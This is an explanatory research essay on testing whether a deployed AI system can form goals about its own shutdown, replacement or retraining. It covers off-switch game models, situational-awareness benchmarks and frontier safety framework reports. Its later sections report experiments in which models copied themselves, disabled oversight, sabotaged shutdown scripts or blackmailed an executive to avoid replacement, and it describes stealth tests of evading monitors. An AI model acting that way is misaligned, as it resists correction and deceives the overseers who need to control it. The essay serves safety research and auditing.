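# Verifying from outside that a deployed AI system cannot form goals about how it is run, and whether the limit survives fine-tuning and tools

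## The claim that a system cannot form goals about how it is run

A developer can argue that an AI system is safe because it lacks an ability that some harm would require. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. In one version, the developer claims that the system cannot form goals about its operating conditions (whether it is on, whether anyone retrains, replaces, monitors or copies it, and what memory, tools, computing power and work it gets). Few researchers have tested that exact claim, and the evidence from related work applies to it only in part. Most of that evidence comes from tests of situational awareness (a system's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, and its ability to use that knowledge) and from attempts to remove hazardous knowledge from models.

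The developer of a hypothetical billing-support agent states that the agent cannot form goals about its own shutdown, replacement, retraining or workload. The developer trained the agent's mid-sized language model on data filtered to remove text about the training, testing and shutdown of AI systems. The agent keeps no memory between sessions. It has two tools, or outside functions the model can call: one looks up a customer's account and the other issues a refund.

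A goal here is a represented outcome that steers a system's choices over several steps. This definition does not require feeling or consciousness. Suppose the hypothetical agent looks up an account, compares two charges and issues a refund, and a representation of the corrected bill guides each step. The developer can accept that the corrected bill is a goal. The developer claims only that an outcome such as "the agent is still running next week" could never guide the agent's choices in this way.

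The claim also depends on whether "agent" means the model or the system. The model is the set of numbers, called weights, that training produces. The system is the model together with its instructions, memory, tools and surrounding software. If an engineer connects the invented agent to a database of past conversations, the model stays the same, but the system changes because it can now carry information from one conversation to the next. A statement that was true of the original system may therefore be false of the new one.

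### Does not, may not, cannot

Suppose the developer supports its claim with a year of logs in which its customer service agent never objected to shutdown. The logs are evidence of propensity, which is what a system tends to do in ordinary use. They are weak evidence even of that, because customers ask about their bills and nobody tells the agent it will be replaced. A system that could form goals about how it is run, but had no occasion to, would produce the same logs.

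Next the developer produces the agent's instructions, which deny it permission to take any action concerning its own operation. To check this, an outsider would read the instructions and test how reliably the agent follows them. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews experiments in which an explicit instruction against a harmful act made the act rarer but did not eliminate it. Even perfect compliance would leave the agent able to take the forbidden actions, and its refusal would last only as long as the training or instruction behind it.

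The claim that a system cannot form goals about how it is run is a claim about capability, which is what a system can do when someone has prompted, equipped and trained it well for the task, whether or not it normally does it. Logs and instructions do not establish that a capability is absent. The evidence has to come from people who tried hard to bring the capability out and failed, and who can explain why their failure reflects the system and not their own lack of effort. Their attempts should include fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Ordinary questioning may not distinguish a suppressed capability, which is still in the weights, from an absent one, which the model would have to learn. That difference determines how long the limit will last once a customer starts to adapt the model.

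Chin notes that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, described its 2024 evaluations of OpenAI's o1 model as tests of capability and not of propensity. The tests could show that o1 was able to pursue a goal deceptively, but not how often it would do so in daily work. A developer's report that its system never does something can therefore be true even when a tester correctly reports that the system is able to do it.

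### Why a goal can give a reason to keep running

The safety case for such a limit goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteract them. For example, a robot whose only goal is to play good chess has a reason to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) applies the same reasoning to other conditions: more resources allow better chess, a changed goal means less chess, and copies of the robot can play more games. These conditions all concern how the robot is run, and a harmless goal is enough to give it an interest in them without anyone programming that interest. Omohundro allows exceptions for what he calls "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off,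 but thinks them irrelevant to most real systems.

In a talk on the 2008 paper, Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Part of his argument depends on the system having some ability to model the future effects of its actions, and this condition is very important to an inability claim. A chess program that searches board positions has a goal in a limited sense, but it cannot connect that goal with a power switch because it represents nothing beyond those positions. The invented agent's developer is in effect claiming that its product resembles this chess program.

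Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned the informal argument into a small mathematical model. A robot can take an action worth U to a human, and the robot is uncertain what U is. It has three moves. It can act at once and bypass the human, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it (U) or presses the off switch (0). The robot's payoff is the human's payoff. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, the robot's incentive to leave the switch working is

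Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0),

the expected value of waiting minus the better of the two alternatives.

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. A rational human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 5, and Δ is 3. Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, but the human presses the switch by mistake one time in ten. Waiting is worth 9 and acting at once is worth 10, so Δ is −1 and the robot does better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. A robot that is certain of its objective has a reason to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational.

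That result suggested building machines that are uncertain about what people want. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) showed that this remedy weakens when the human and the machine know different things. In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. Old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0; new code is worth −5 and +5. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always waits for approval, the pair's best average payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the average rises to 1.75. A perfectly helpful assistant with a perfectly rational user therefore does best by sometimes bypassing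 the off switch. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the assistant less information makes it defer less, so a developer cannot assume that withholding information always makes a system easier to stop.

Both models assume an agent that understands the game, including the switch and what pressing it would do. The developer of the invented agent claims that it lacks this understanding, which is a different approach to safety and partly conflicts with the first. An agent needs a representation of shutdown to wait for a human because the human's decision carries information. It also needs one to repair a broken shutdown button, which Nate Soares and colleagues listed in 2015 among the marks of a system that accepts correction. A system with the claimed inability could do neither, and like a thermostat, it would fail to resist shutdown only because it has no representation of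 it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the inference from "staying on would help achieve this goal" to "the agent will probably try to stay on". An agent may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for human preferences, may favour shutting down when asked. The conclusion does not follow without assumptions about what the goals are and how much each weighs. Thorstad mainly objects to using this inference to predict existential catastrophe, but the gap he identifies also exists in less extreme cases.

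Turner and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting of states and rewards, the best policies for most reward functions tend to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is permanent and closes off every other option. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that Turner and colleagues offer no extended argument for the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports an analysis that found no general bias toward self-preservation, but replies that the argument does not need one, because shutdown partway through a goal that takes time makes success less likely by definition.

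The reply is sound, but much depends on the length of the task. The invented agent needs only a few minutes to correct one bill, so a shutdown would interrupt very little. If it had memory and a dispute that ran for three weeks, a shutdown would interrupt far more. The critics have shown that a goal does not make resistance inevitable, but they have not ruled out a reason to resist. A developer who could prove that its system is unable to represent that reason would not have to wait for the dispute to end.

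### Systems that someone could wrong

Some people want the limit for the sake of the systems themselves. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *AI systems must not confuse users about their sentience or moral status*, imagines a companion chatbot, Joy, whose user Sam loses a job and can no longer pay the subscription. Joy reacts to the prospect of deletion with what looks like terror. Sam owes Joy something if it is sentient and would be making any sacrifice for nothing if it isn't, but has no way to find out which is true. Schwitzgebel proposes a "Design Policy of the Excluded Middle", under which developers build only systems that are clearly not conscious or that clearly deserve moral consideration. He offers this as a default that allows exceptions. A system unable to form any goal about its own deletion would lack one of the features that make Joy's case hard.

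Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, concede that the most obvious way to avoid mistreating AI systems that merit moral consideration is never to create them, but they call this option possibly unrealistic and "perhaps fleeting". They also count stunting, which is deliberately holding back a system's capacities, among the wrongs a developer could commit against such a system. Declining to build a capacity is therefore ethically safer than later removing it from a system that might already have interests.

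Showing that a system cannot form goals about how it is run would not settle whether it can feel. Schwitzgebel thinks that lizards and crabs probably feel real pain, though nobody supposes that a crab makes plans about its own replacement. Bradley and Saad add that, on some philosophical views, desires or agency can ground moral standing without consciousness. Even on those views, the finding would rule out only desires about how the system is run. The system's own denials would not settle whether it can feel either. Schwitzgebel recommends training non-conscious language models to deny that they have feelings, which is sensible for protecting users, but a denial produced by training is evidence of how the system was trained rather than of whether it feels.

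### The claim in a form an auditor could test

An auditor is a party outside the developer that checks the developer's claims against evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of leading AI companies, sets out graded levels of assurance. At every level, an auditor needs a claim precise enough to be proved wrong. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments, and warns that ambiguous claims put people who use or are affected by AI systems at risk. The claim "Our agent cannot form goals about how it is run" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which system or goals the developer means, what anyone may do to the system before the claim stops applying, or when the claim expires.

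The claim's definition of goals needs the most care. It should cover continued operation both as a means to finishing a task, as with Omohundro's chess robot, and as an end in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case of the second kind. A person wants an agent to shut down, but the agent earns reward for each step towards shutdown, so it has an incentive to keep running and collect more. The definition should also exclude behaviour that merely resembles a goal. If the invented agent starts to close conversations early, its workload falls. But training may simply have rewarded short conversations, in which case no representation of workload guides the choice. The auditor would have to test whether the agent still closes conversations early when doing so no longer reduces its work.

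For the invented agent, with invented limits, the full claim might read:

> The system consists of the model weights identified in the audit file, the current instructions, and the account-lookup and refund tools. It has no memory between sessions. Under any prompt, it cannot represent its own shutdown, replacement, retraining or workload as an outcome and choose actions over several steps to cause or prevent it, whether as a means to another goal or for its own sake. This remains true after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples of any content, and after adding a memory store or any tool on the attached list. The claim expires after six months, or earlier if the developer changes the weights, instructions, tools or memory beyond these limits. One demonstration of such a goal within the limits would refute the claim.

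## Which capabilities such goals would need

A developer can defend an inability claim of this kind with a short argument:

1. To form and pursue a goal about its operating conditions, a system must represent those conditions as its own, hold the goal long enough to act on it, and link its actions to changes in the conditions.
2. This system lacks at least one of these capabilities.
3. Therefore this system cannot form and pursue such a goal.

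The argument is valid. If all three capabilities are necessary, the absence of any one is enough to rule out such a goal, and the developer does not have to show that the three together would produce one. But premise 1 is false if even one system pursues such a goal without one of the capabilities. Premise 2 has to be tested, and nobody can design the tests until the capabilities have exact definitions.

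### Self-location, persistence and causal prediction

Self-location is a system's ability to represent an operating condition as its own. A model that can explain how companies retire old chatbots has self-location only if it can apply that explanation to the system it is part of. How much self-knowledge this takes depends on the condition. One sentence about a server might be enough for a goal about shutdown, but a goal about copying takes more. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) divides self-replication into copying the model's own weights to an outside server and adapting to the new environment. An agent has to find its weights before it can copy them.

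A system can have self-location and little else. Suppose a customer tells a chat model that the company will replace it on Friday, and the model correctly infers that another model will answer Saturday's questions. The model has only self-location if none of its later replies depends on that inference and it doesn't connect any reply it could give with the replacement.

Persistence is the ability to keep a represented outcome guiding actions over several steps. A car's navigation program has it when it keeps the same destination through six hours of detours, even though it represents nothing about the car being scrapped. A language model can have persistence without a memory store, because it works from the whole conversation so far each time it replies. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, draws on other philosophers' work to argue that a model carries beliefs and intentions forward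 in this way within a single chat. The invented billing agent's lack of memory therefore limits its persistence between sessions but not within one.

Causal prediction is the ability to predict, rightly or wrongly, that an available action would change the condition. A scheduling program in a data centre may predict exactly which command stops which process without having a marker for its own process or keeping any information between commands. Wrong predictions count because a system can have a goal it has no chance of achieving. If the billing agent asked every customer to complain about its planned replacement, it would be pursuing a goal with a poor plan. A developer who removes every effective tool has shown that such attempts would fail, but not that the agent could not make them.

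Chin attributes self-preserving behaviour in experiments to goal-directed activity combined with tools and situational awareness, rather than to a survival instinct. Uuk and colleagues split situational awareness into self-knowledge, inferences about the system's situation, and actions that fit both. None of these three components covers persistence, so a test of situational awareness may not measure it.

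Sekatskaya lists five criteria for a digital agent: self-preservation, starting actions unprompted, psychological continuity over time, responsiveness to reasons, and a stable personality. She thinks current language models already meet the self-preservation criterion to some degree, and if she is right, premise 2 is false of those models. Uuk and colleagues, who reviewed studies of systems available up to mid-2025, rate the evidence for self-preservation as only "weakly plausible". A developer could not treat all five criteria as necessary conditions, because a system that never starts anything unprompted and has no stable personality could still form a goal about shutdown in the middle of a task.

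### Five levels of situational awareness

*The Reasoning Trap* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) divides situational awareness into five levels. The right-hand column below applies these levels to premise 1.

| Level | What the system can do | Which goals about operating conditions require it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-recognition | Identify itself as an AI or a language model | None in full: the system must connect the condition with its own actions, but it does not need the concept "AI" |
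| 2. Context recognition | Tell one setting from another, such as a test from real use | Some goals about monitoring |
| 3. Training awareness | Understand properties of its training, its reward signals and its design constraints | Goals about retraining, at least in outline |
| 4. Strategic awareness | Reason about how its outputs affect its future existence, modification or deployment | Any goal about shutdown, replacement or retraining that the system works out for itself |
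| 5. Self-modelling | Predict its own behaviour, model the limits of its reasoning, and reason about how it would act if it were different | None |

The argument therefore depends mainly on level 4. But the definition of level 4 does not mention workload, computing power or memory, so a test based on it could miss a goal about any of these.

Sahoo and colleagues present each level as building on the one below, so that a system reaches level 4 after it has understood that training shaped its behaviour and that the current conversation may be an evaluation. But an agent that reads an email saying its server will be switched off at five o'clock can reason about its future existence without knowing anything about training. So an auditor who finds that a system fails at level 3 cannot infer that it would fail at level 4.

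The paper also proposes a set of tests called the "Mirror Test", with probes for each level. One level 4 probe tells the model that someone is evaluating its helpfulness, then describes a question whose truthful answer would make it look unhelpful. The score is the share of answers that put the evaluator's satisfaction before the truth. A model that has only learned to please people would score highly on this probe without representing its own future. A better probe for premise 1 would vary only whether the agent's choice affects its own continued operation or that of an unrelated program.

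### Whether better reasoning produces self-knowledge

The invented agent's developer filtered its training data. Sahoo and colleagues argue that such filtering fails because a system that reasons well enough can infer facts about itself that it was never given.

One argument is that any general improvement in a model's reasoning also improves its reasoning about itself, because the same rules of logic apply and the same layers of the network process both kinds of text. The rule that leads from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", for instance, is valid whether P concerns the weather or the reasoner. According to the accompanying theorem, if a system already has at least one premise about itself, better general reasoning never lowers its situational awareness, and a large enough improvement raises it. The system can gain this awareness by deduction from stated premises, by induction from patterns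 across many conversations, or by abduction, which is inference to the best explanation. For example, a system that registers its fixed knowledge cut-off and its lack of memory might conclude by abduction that it is a language model with fixed training data.

*The Reasoning Trap* is a position paper without experiments, and its proof has weaknesses. A rule can be valid for every subject without a model having learned to apply it equally well to all of them. Using the same layers for different subjects does not guarantee equal skill either, since a model processes English and Finnish with the same layers and can be fluent in one and poor in the other.

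The paper's main example of deduction has a different problem. A system reasons that models trained on human feedback match human preferences, that its own outputs match human preferences, and that it probably had such training too. Sahoo and colleagues label this step modus ponens, but it runs the conditional backwards, like inferring rain from a wet street. The step is a guess at an explanation, and a good guess requires some knowledge of the alternatives. The system then makes another such guess when it concludes from a pattern of escalating questions that it is in a safety evaluation. To conclude that failure would lead to its modification, it also needs the premise that developers retrain or withhold systems that fail evaluations. Models cannot get that premise from logic. They learn it from writing about AI development, which the hypothetical developer removed.

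Sahoo and colleagues anticipate the appeal to filtering and reply that the interaction itself can supply premises about the system, and that an AI system's general knowledge about AI systems is also knowledge about itself. The reply is strong for the billing agent, because its instructions and tool descriptions contain information about what it is. A customer can also type in whatever the filter took out, for example that the company deletes bots with bad ratings, and the agent can draw conclusions from it by ordinary reasoning. Filtering may make the agent less likely to infer such things unaided, and Sahoo and colleagues accept that limiting a system's access to premises about itself could give a margin of safety. But filtering cannot support a claim about what the agent could do across all possible prompts.

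The step from training awareness to strategic awareness also depends on the premise that staying deployed is useful to the system. Sahoo and colleagues call this step pure deduction from what the system established at earlier levels, but no earlier level includes a judgement about what is useful. A task can supply that judgement, as in Omohundro's example of the chess robot. The gap in the deduction is therefore small for an agent with a long task and larger for a system that answers single questions.

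Sahoo and colleagues further propose that gains in the three kinds of reasoning multiply. With δD, δI and δA as the improvements in deduction, induction and abduction, they take the gain in situational awareness to be proportional to

(1 + δD)(1 + δI)(1 + δA) − 1.

An improvement of 0.9 in deduction alone gives 0.9, while 0.3 in each kind of reasoning gives 1.197, about a third more. The extra third comes from the choice of formula, not from any measurement. The argument still gives an auditor a good reason to repeat the tests whenever a developer improves a model's general reasoning, even if they added no new text about AI.

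### A scale for self-awareness and goal formation

A system can know a great deal about itself without having any goal. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) rates self-awareness and goal formation separately, as two of seven dimensions of self-directed behaviour, each scored from 0 (an inert system) to 5.

| Level | Self-awareness | Goal formation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has no internal model of its abilities or identity | Carries out only the immediate task in the prompt |
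| 2 | Recites fixed facts about itself | Breaks an assigned goal into steps by following a template |
| 3 | Models its current state and abilities accurately | Changes its sub-goals as needed to reach an assigned goal |
| 4 | Defends a continuous identity and reflects on its own thinking | Generates and pursues long-term objectives that no user prompted |
| 5 | Has full access to its own architecture and revises its model of itself | Defines its own purpose and overrides tasks that conflict with it |

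Proving that a system stays below level 4 of goal formation, where a system first has objectives of its own, would not prove that it cannot form goals about how it is run. An agent at level 3 can already adopt "prevent the shutdown" as a sub-goal of an assigned task. If it also models its current state accurately, it comes close to meeting premise 1.

Levels 2 and 3 of self-awareness are hard to tell apart by testing. A model that states its name and its maker may be repeating a sentence from training, and Uuk and colleagues find that current tests of self-knowledge do not separate knowledge from memorisation. Presgraves rated three agents built for tasks such as coding (Claude Code, Manus and Hermes) at 3 for goal formation during a task but only 2 for self-awareness, which suggests that self-awareness is the capability they lack. These ratings are weak evidence because Presgraves was the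 only rater and scored the agents mostly from public documentation as of May 2026.

The scale also gives each system separate scores for when it is working and when it is idle. To earn a 4 for idle periods, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test, in which an evaluator removes every prompt, schedule and outside event and checks whether the system still does anything that originates in its internal state. Only one of six systems passed: Airi, a companion program that Presgraves built. Airi runs on a timer, but Presgraves argues that the timer only allocates computing time and that the content comes from the program's internal state. A rater who rejected that distinction would cap the affected scores at 2. The test may help to detect goals that last between tasks, but a system that fails it could still form a goal about shutdown halfway through a task. Failing the test therefore does not support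 the claim that a system cannot form goals about how it is run.

### Four hard cases for the premise

In the 1960s, engineers at Johns Hopkins University built a robot that wandered the corridors of a laboratory, found wall outlets and plugged itself in to recharge. A few dozen transistors controlled it, and it had no computer. The robot kept itself running without any concept of itself, but this is consistent with premise 1 because it had no goal in the sense that the developer's claim uses. Its sensors steered it towards black outlets on white walls, and nothing in its circuits represented a charged battery as an outcome.

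*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes a design in which one module monitors the agent's internal state. When a vehicle's battery runs low, the module produces candidate goals, such as recharging at station A, recharging at station B or replacing the battery. It selects the best one under the vehicle's rules and preferences and passes it to a planner. The vehicle is then steered over many steps by a represented outcome that concerns its own power supply. It needs no concept of itself to do this, because a number for the battery level is enough, and that number refers to this vehicle only because engineers wired it to this battery. Premise 1 is therefore false if "as its own" requires a self-concept, and can be true only if the phrase means that the system has a state that tracks the condition and uses it to choose its own actions.

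Trial-and-error learning can produce similar behaviour with even fewer capabilities. In a task from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent must cross a cell that stops it half the time, unless it first takes a longer path over a button that disables the interruption. If reaching the exit is worth R and the detour reduces the reward by d, the direct path is worth R/2 on average and the detour R − d, so pressing the button earns more on average whenever d is less than R/2. An agent can learn to press the button because doing so has earned more reward, without any representation of interruption. The developer's claim could be true of this agent even though it disables the mechanism that stops it. An auditor who confirms that a system cannot form goals about shutdown should therefore test separately whether it interferes with shutdown. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the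 same task with agents built on language models, which could represent the interruption if their instructions mention it.

An agent that treats a shutdown notice as an obstacle represents the shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown in about nine runs out of ten. They may have treated the script as an obstacle to finishing the task, much like a missing file. An auditor could test this by having the script shut down a separate machine that holds the problems. If the agent blocked that script just as readily, its response probably would not depend on the shutdown being its own. Even then, to block its own shutdown the agent has to connect the script with what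 it will be able to do next, and premise 1 requires no more self-location than that. The agent has a goal about its operating conditions for as long as the task lasts.

Thorstad adds that a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by clarifying the instructions, even when those instructions stated that a more capable system would replace the model. This suggests that staying on was a temporary goal that served the task, not a standing one. Some researchers find this reassuring, because an operator who controls the task can also remove the temporary goal. Others doubt that the difference changes the risk much, because an agent that works out afresh in every task that shutdown would interrupt it will behave much like one that always has the goal.

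Sometimes a person supplies the goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that people might deliberately give an AI system a goal of self-preservation, either because they would welcome the replacement of humanity or because they want a more human-like companion. A more ordinary case is a stronger counterexample to premise 1. Suppose an engineer has given the billing agent a tool for restarting processes, and a customer or another agent instructs it to keep a process named "billing-7" running. The agent checks the process every few steps and restarts it when it stops. Billing-7 is the agent's own process, but nothing in the agent represents that fact. The agent is pursuing a goal about its own operating conditions without self-location, so premise 1 is false of goals that someone gives to a system.

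What a model writes about self-preservation, including when it plays a character who fears deletion, is poor evidence of its goals, because training changes it so easily. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) includes answers from assistants with different training. One assistant called self-preservation important for any intelligent system, and another denied seeking it. Two answers from the same kind of training took opposite positions.

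If a character's deletion happens only in a story, its fear of deletion affects only the story. But if a user casts the model as an AI on a particular server that its owners will wipe tonight, and the model really has tools on that server, the character's goal can lead to real actions. Learning that the model was only acting would not help the server's owners. Sekatskaya regards the inert, helpful tool as a persona too, so a model's usual modesty is not evidence against such goals.

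### The wording that survives

Premise 1 holds for goals that a system forms itself, provided that it does not demand a self-concept:

A system needs three capabilities to form a goal about one of its operating conditions, even if the goal is only a passing means to a task. It must have a state that tracks the condition and affects which actions it chooses. It must keep the goal for as many steps as the attempt takes. It must also connect at least one available action with a change in the condition.

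If someone supplies the goal, the system needs only persistence and causal prediction, and the instruction can provide much of that prediction by naming the action to take.

A standing goal has to outlast the task, while a passing goal about shutdown has to last only until the task ends. Sifakis draws a similar line between invariant goals, which an agent must respect at all times, and transient goals, which it drops once it has achieved them. Added memory is one way for a standing goal to persist. A system without memory could still have a standing goal, because training could have built it into the weights, so that every new session would start with it.

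The billing agent's developer claimed that the agent could not pursue such goals "under any prompt". This claim covers goals that a customer supplies, so filtering the training data cannot establish it. The developer also cannot say that the agent lacks persistence within a session, because correcting a bill already takes several steps. The only remaining capability the agent might lack is causal prediction, and a customer can supply that by telling the agent to ask other customers to protest against its replacement. The developer could more plausibly claim only that the agent cannot form a goal about how it is run unless a prompt, a tool or another agent supplies the goal or the facts needed to work it out.

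## What tests of current systems have found

The billing agent's developer can still claim that the agent cannot arrive at a goal about how it is run unless someone supplies the goal or the facts behind it. This claim is easier to believe if comparable systems have failed to form such goals on their own when testers gave them the chance. Researchers have rarely tested the claim directly. They have mostly measured the component capabilities separately, and models do much better on some than on others.

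### What models know about themselves

In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of more than 13,000 questions in seven groups. The right-hand column below relates each group to the three capabilities in premise 1.

| Task type | What the model has to do | Capability it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Answer questions about language models and about itself | Self-location |
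| Influence | Work out how its outputs could affect the world | Causal prediction |
| Introspection | Report or predict properties of its own processing | Self-location |
| Stages | Tell whether a text comes from training, a test or real use | Self-location, for goals about monitoring |
| Self-recognition | Pick out text that it wrote | Self-location |
| Identity leverage | Follow instructions that depend on knowing what it is | Self-location |
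| Anti-imitation | Do things that a pure imitator of human text would fail to do | None directly |

None of the question groups tests persistence, because a typical question ends with a single answer. Laine and colleagues gave the questions to sixteen models. All of them beat chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, fell well short of the human baseline on some tasks. Those models are now old, and current ones may score higher. A more lasting finding is that models trained as chat assistants did better than the same models before that training, although their general knowledge had not improved. General knowledge only partly predicted the scores, so an auditor can't estimate a model's self-knowledge from its size or its scores on other benchmarks.

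Uuk and colleagues criticised tests of self-knowledge because a good score on factual questions may also reflect memorised text. Introspection experiments try to avoid this problem. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, for instance whether its answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests it used information the records did not contain. The method failed on more complex tasks.

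In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials at the best setting.

Neither experiment was about shutdown or workload, and premise 1 does not require introspection. The results matter for the billing agent because its developer relies on a filter that removed text about AI systems. A model that can report some of its own internal states has a source of self-knowledge that filtering text cannot remove, though that source has so far been unreliable.

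### Google's eleven challenges

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes eleven challenges that require a model to reason about itself as an agent in a particular deployment and act on its conclusions. In one, Max Tokens, a setting severely restricts how much text the agent can produce at a time, so it can finish the task only if it notices the restriction and changes the setting. Four more challenges measure stealth, the ability to pursue an objective without raising suspicion. One of them gives the agent a customer support job in which breaking the rules is faster, and a separate system occasionally checks for violations.

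The Max Tokens test is unusually relevant to the developer's claim because the output limit is one of the agent's own operating conditions. An agent needs all three capabilities in premise 1 to pass, but it doesn't need a self-concept and may treat the setting like any other faulty file.

In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges. The testers gave the model up to fifty attempts at each challenge and a scaffold that prompted it to reason and reflect. They tested a similar earlier version of the model, and Google expected the final version to perform about as well. Gemini 3 Pro did clearly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two awareness challenges and much worse on one stealth challenge.

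Google relied on these failures when it judged the safety of Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers had found that the model showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind replied that severe harm was nevertheless very unlikely, because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. Google needed this argument from inability because the evidence about propensity was unfavourable.

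Part of the evidence behind this argument changed within three months. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the next model succeeded almost 100% of the time on three awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, including Max Tokens. Its results on the other awareness challenges were inconsistent and its stealth was similar to Gemini 3 Pro's, so Google placed it below the alert threshold, the point at which a model might soon reach a dangerous level. Google ran these tests in Deep Think mode, which uses more computation on each answer, so the gain may come partly from the mode and not from the weights, though an auditor of the whole system would have to count it either way.

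By February 2026, a commercial model could almost always form and carry out a short-lived goal about one of its own operating conditions, at least in a test where it could access the relevant setting. Google's overall verdict of "not reached" was correct by its own criteria, but those criteria concern whether a model could undermine human control. A model can fall far short of that and still be a counterexample to a claim like the billing developer's.

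### The tracked level of April 2026

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines this combination of capabilities as a "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level. A model is at this level if its "instrumental reasoning abilities" give it enough situational awareness and stealth that, without additional mitigations, Google cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". The framework defines situational awareness as the "ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting" and stealth as the "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms".

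The November 2025 report used almost the same definition for a level called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. At the time, Google classed it as a critical level, a category reserved for severe harm. In the new framework it is a tracked level, which Google introduced for significant risks that appear at lower capabilities. The definition still requires both situational awareness and stealth, so a model that is excellent at the first but poor at the second stays below the level. An auditor who knows only that a model has not reached the level therefore learns little about its situational awareness.

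Google accepts the risk of a model below all of Google's capability levels because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" for serious harm. Once a model reaches the tracked level, Google can no longer make that argument. It then assesses the remaining risk periodically and has to rely on mitigations, or on a judgement that the model is very unlikely to have the necessary propensities.

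Gemini 4 Argon may be close to that point. In the summary of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google writes that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" several thresholds, including this one. Google has not concluded that Argon is at the level, but it no longer has grounds for ruling out the capability in its strongest model, which an inability argument requires. thezvi adds that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models, which makes any failure on a test harder to interpret.

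Other developers have made weaker versions of the same argument. In a pilot report on the risks of its own models, Anthropic (2025) claimed that the models had weak deception capabilities on complex tasks, but added, "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities." OpenAI's August 2024 system card (safety report) for GPT-4o included an assessment by Apollo Research, which found that the model was fairly good at answering questions about itself but weak at reasoning about itself when acting as an agent. Apollo thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. Four months later, Apollo reported different results for OpenAI's next major model, o1.

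### Experiments on shutdown and replacement

Apollo gave o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find internal messages about plans to replace it soon. In a few runs, o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its successor, or to disable the system that monitored it. In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran the experiment with maths problems and a shutdown script. Anthropic gave sixteen models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional firm's email. From the emails, a model could learn that an executive planned to shut it down that day and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, tried to blackmail him.

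Chin collects the rates from these experiments and from a later Anthropic study of training against blackmail.

| Experiment | Condition | Share of runs with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, o1: copying itself and interfering with its replacement | Strongly worded goal | About 2% |
| Apollo, o1: disabling oversight | Strongly worded goal | About 5% |
| Apollo, o1: disabling oversight | No such wording | Under 1% |
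| Palisade, o3: interfering with shutdown | No instruction to comply | 79 of 100 |
| Palisade, o3: interfering with shutdown | Told to allow shutdown | 7 of 100 |
| Palisade, Grok 4: interfering with shutdown | Told that shutdown overrides all other instructions | About 90% |
| Anthropic, Claude: blackmail | Before training on safety principles and stories | 65% |
| Anthropic, Claude: blackmail | After that training | 19% |

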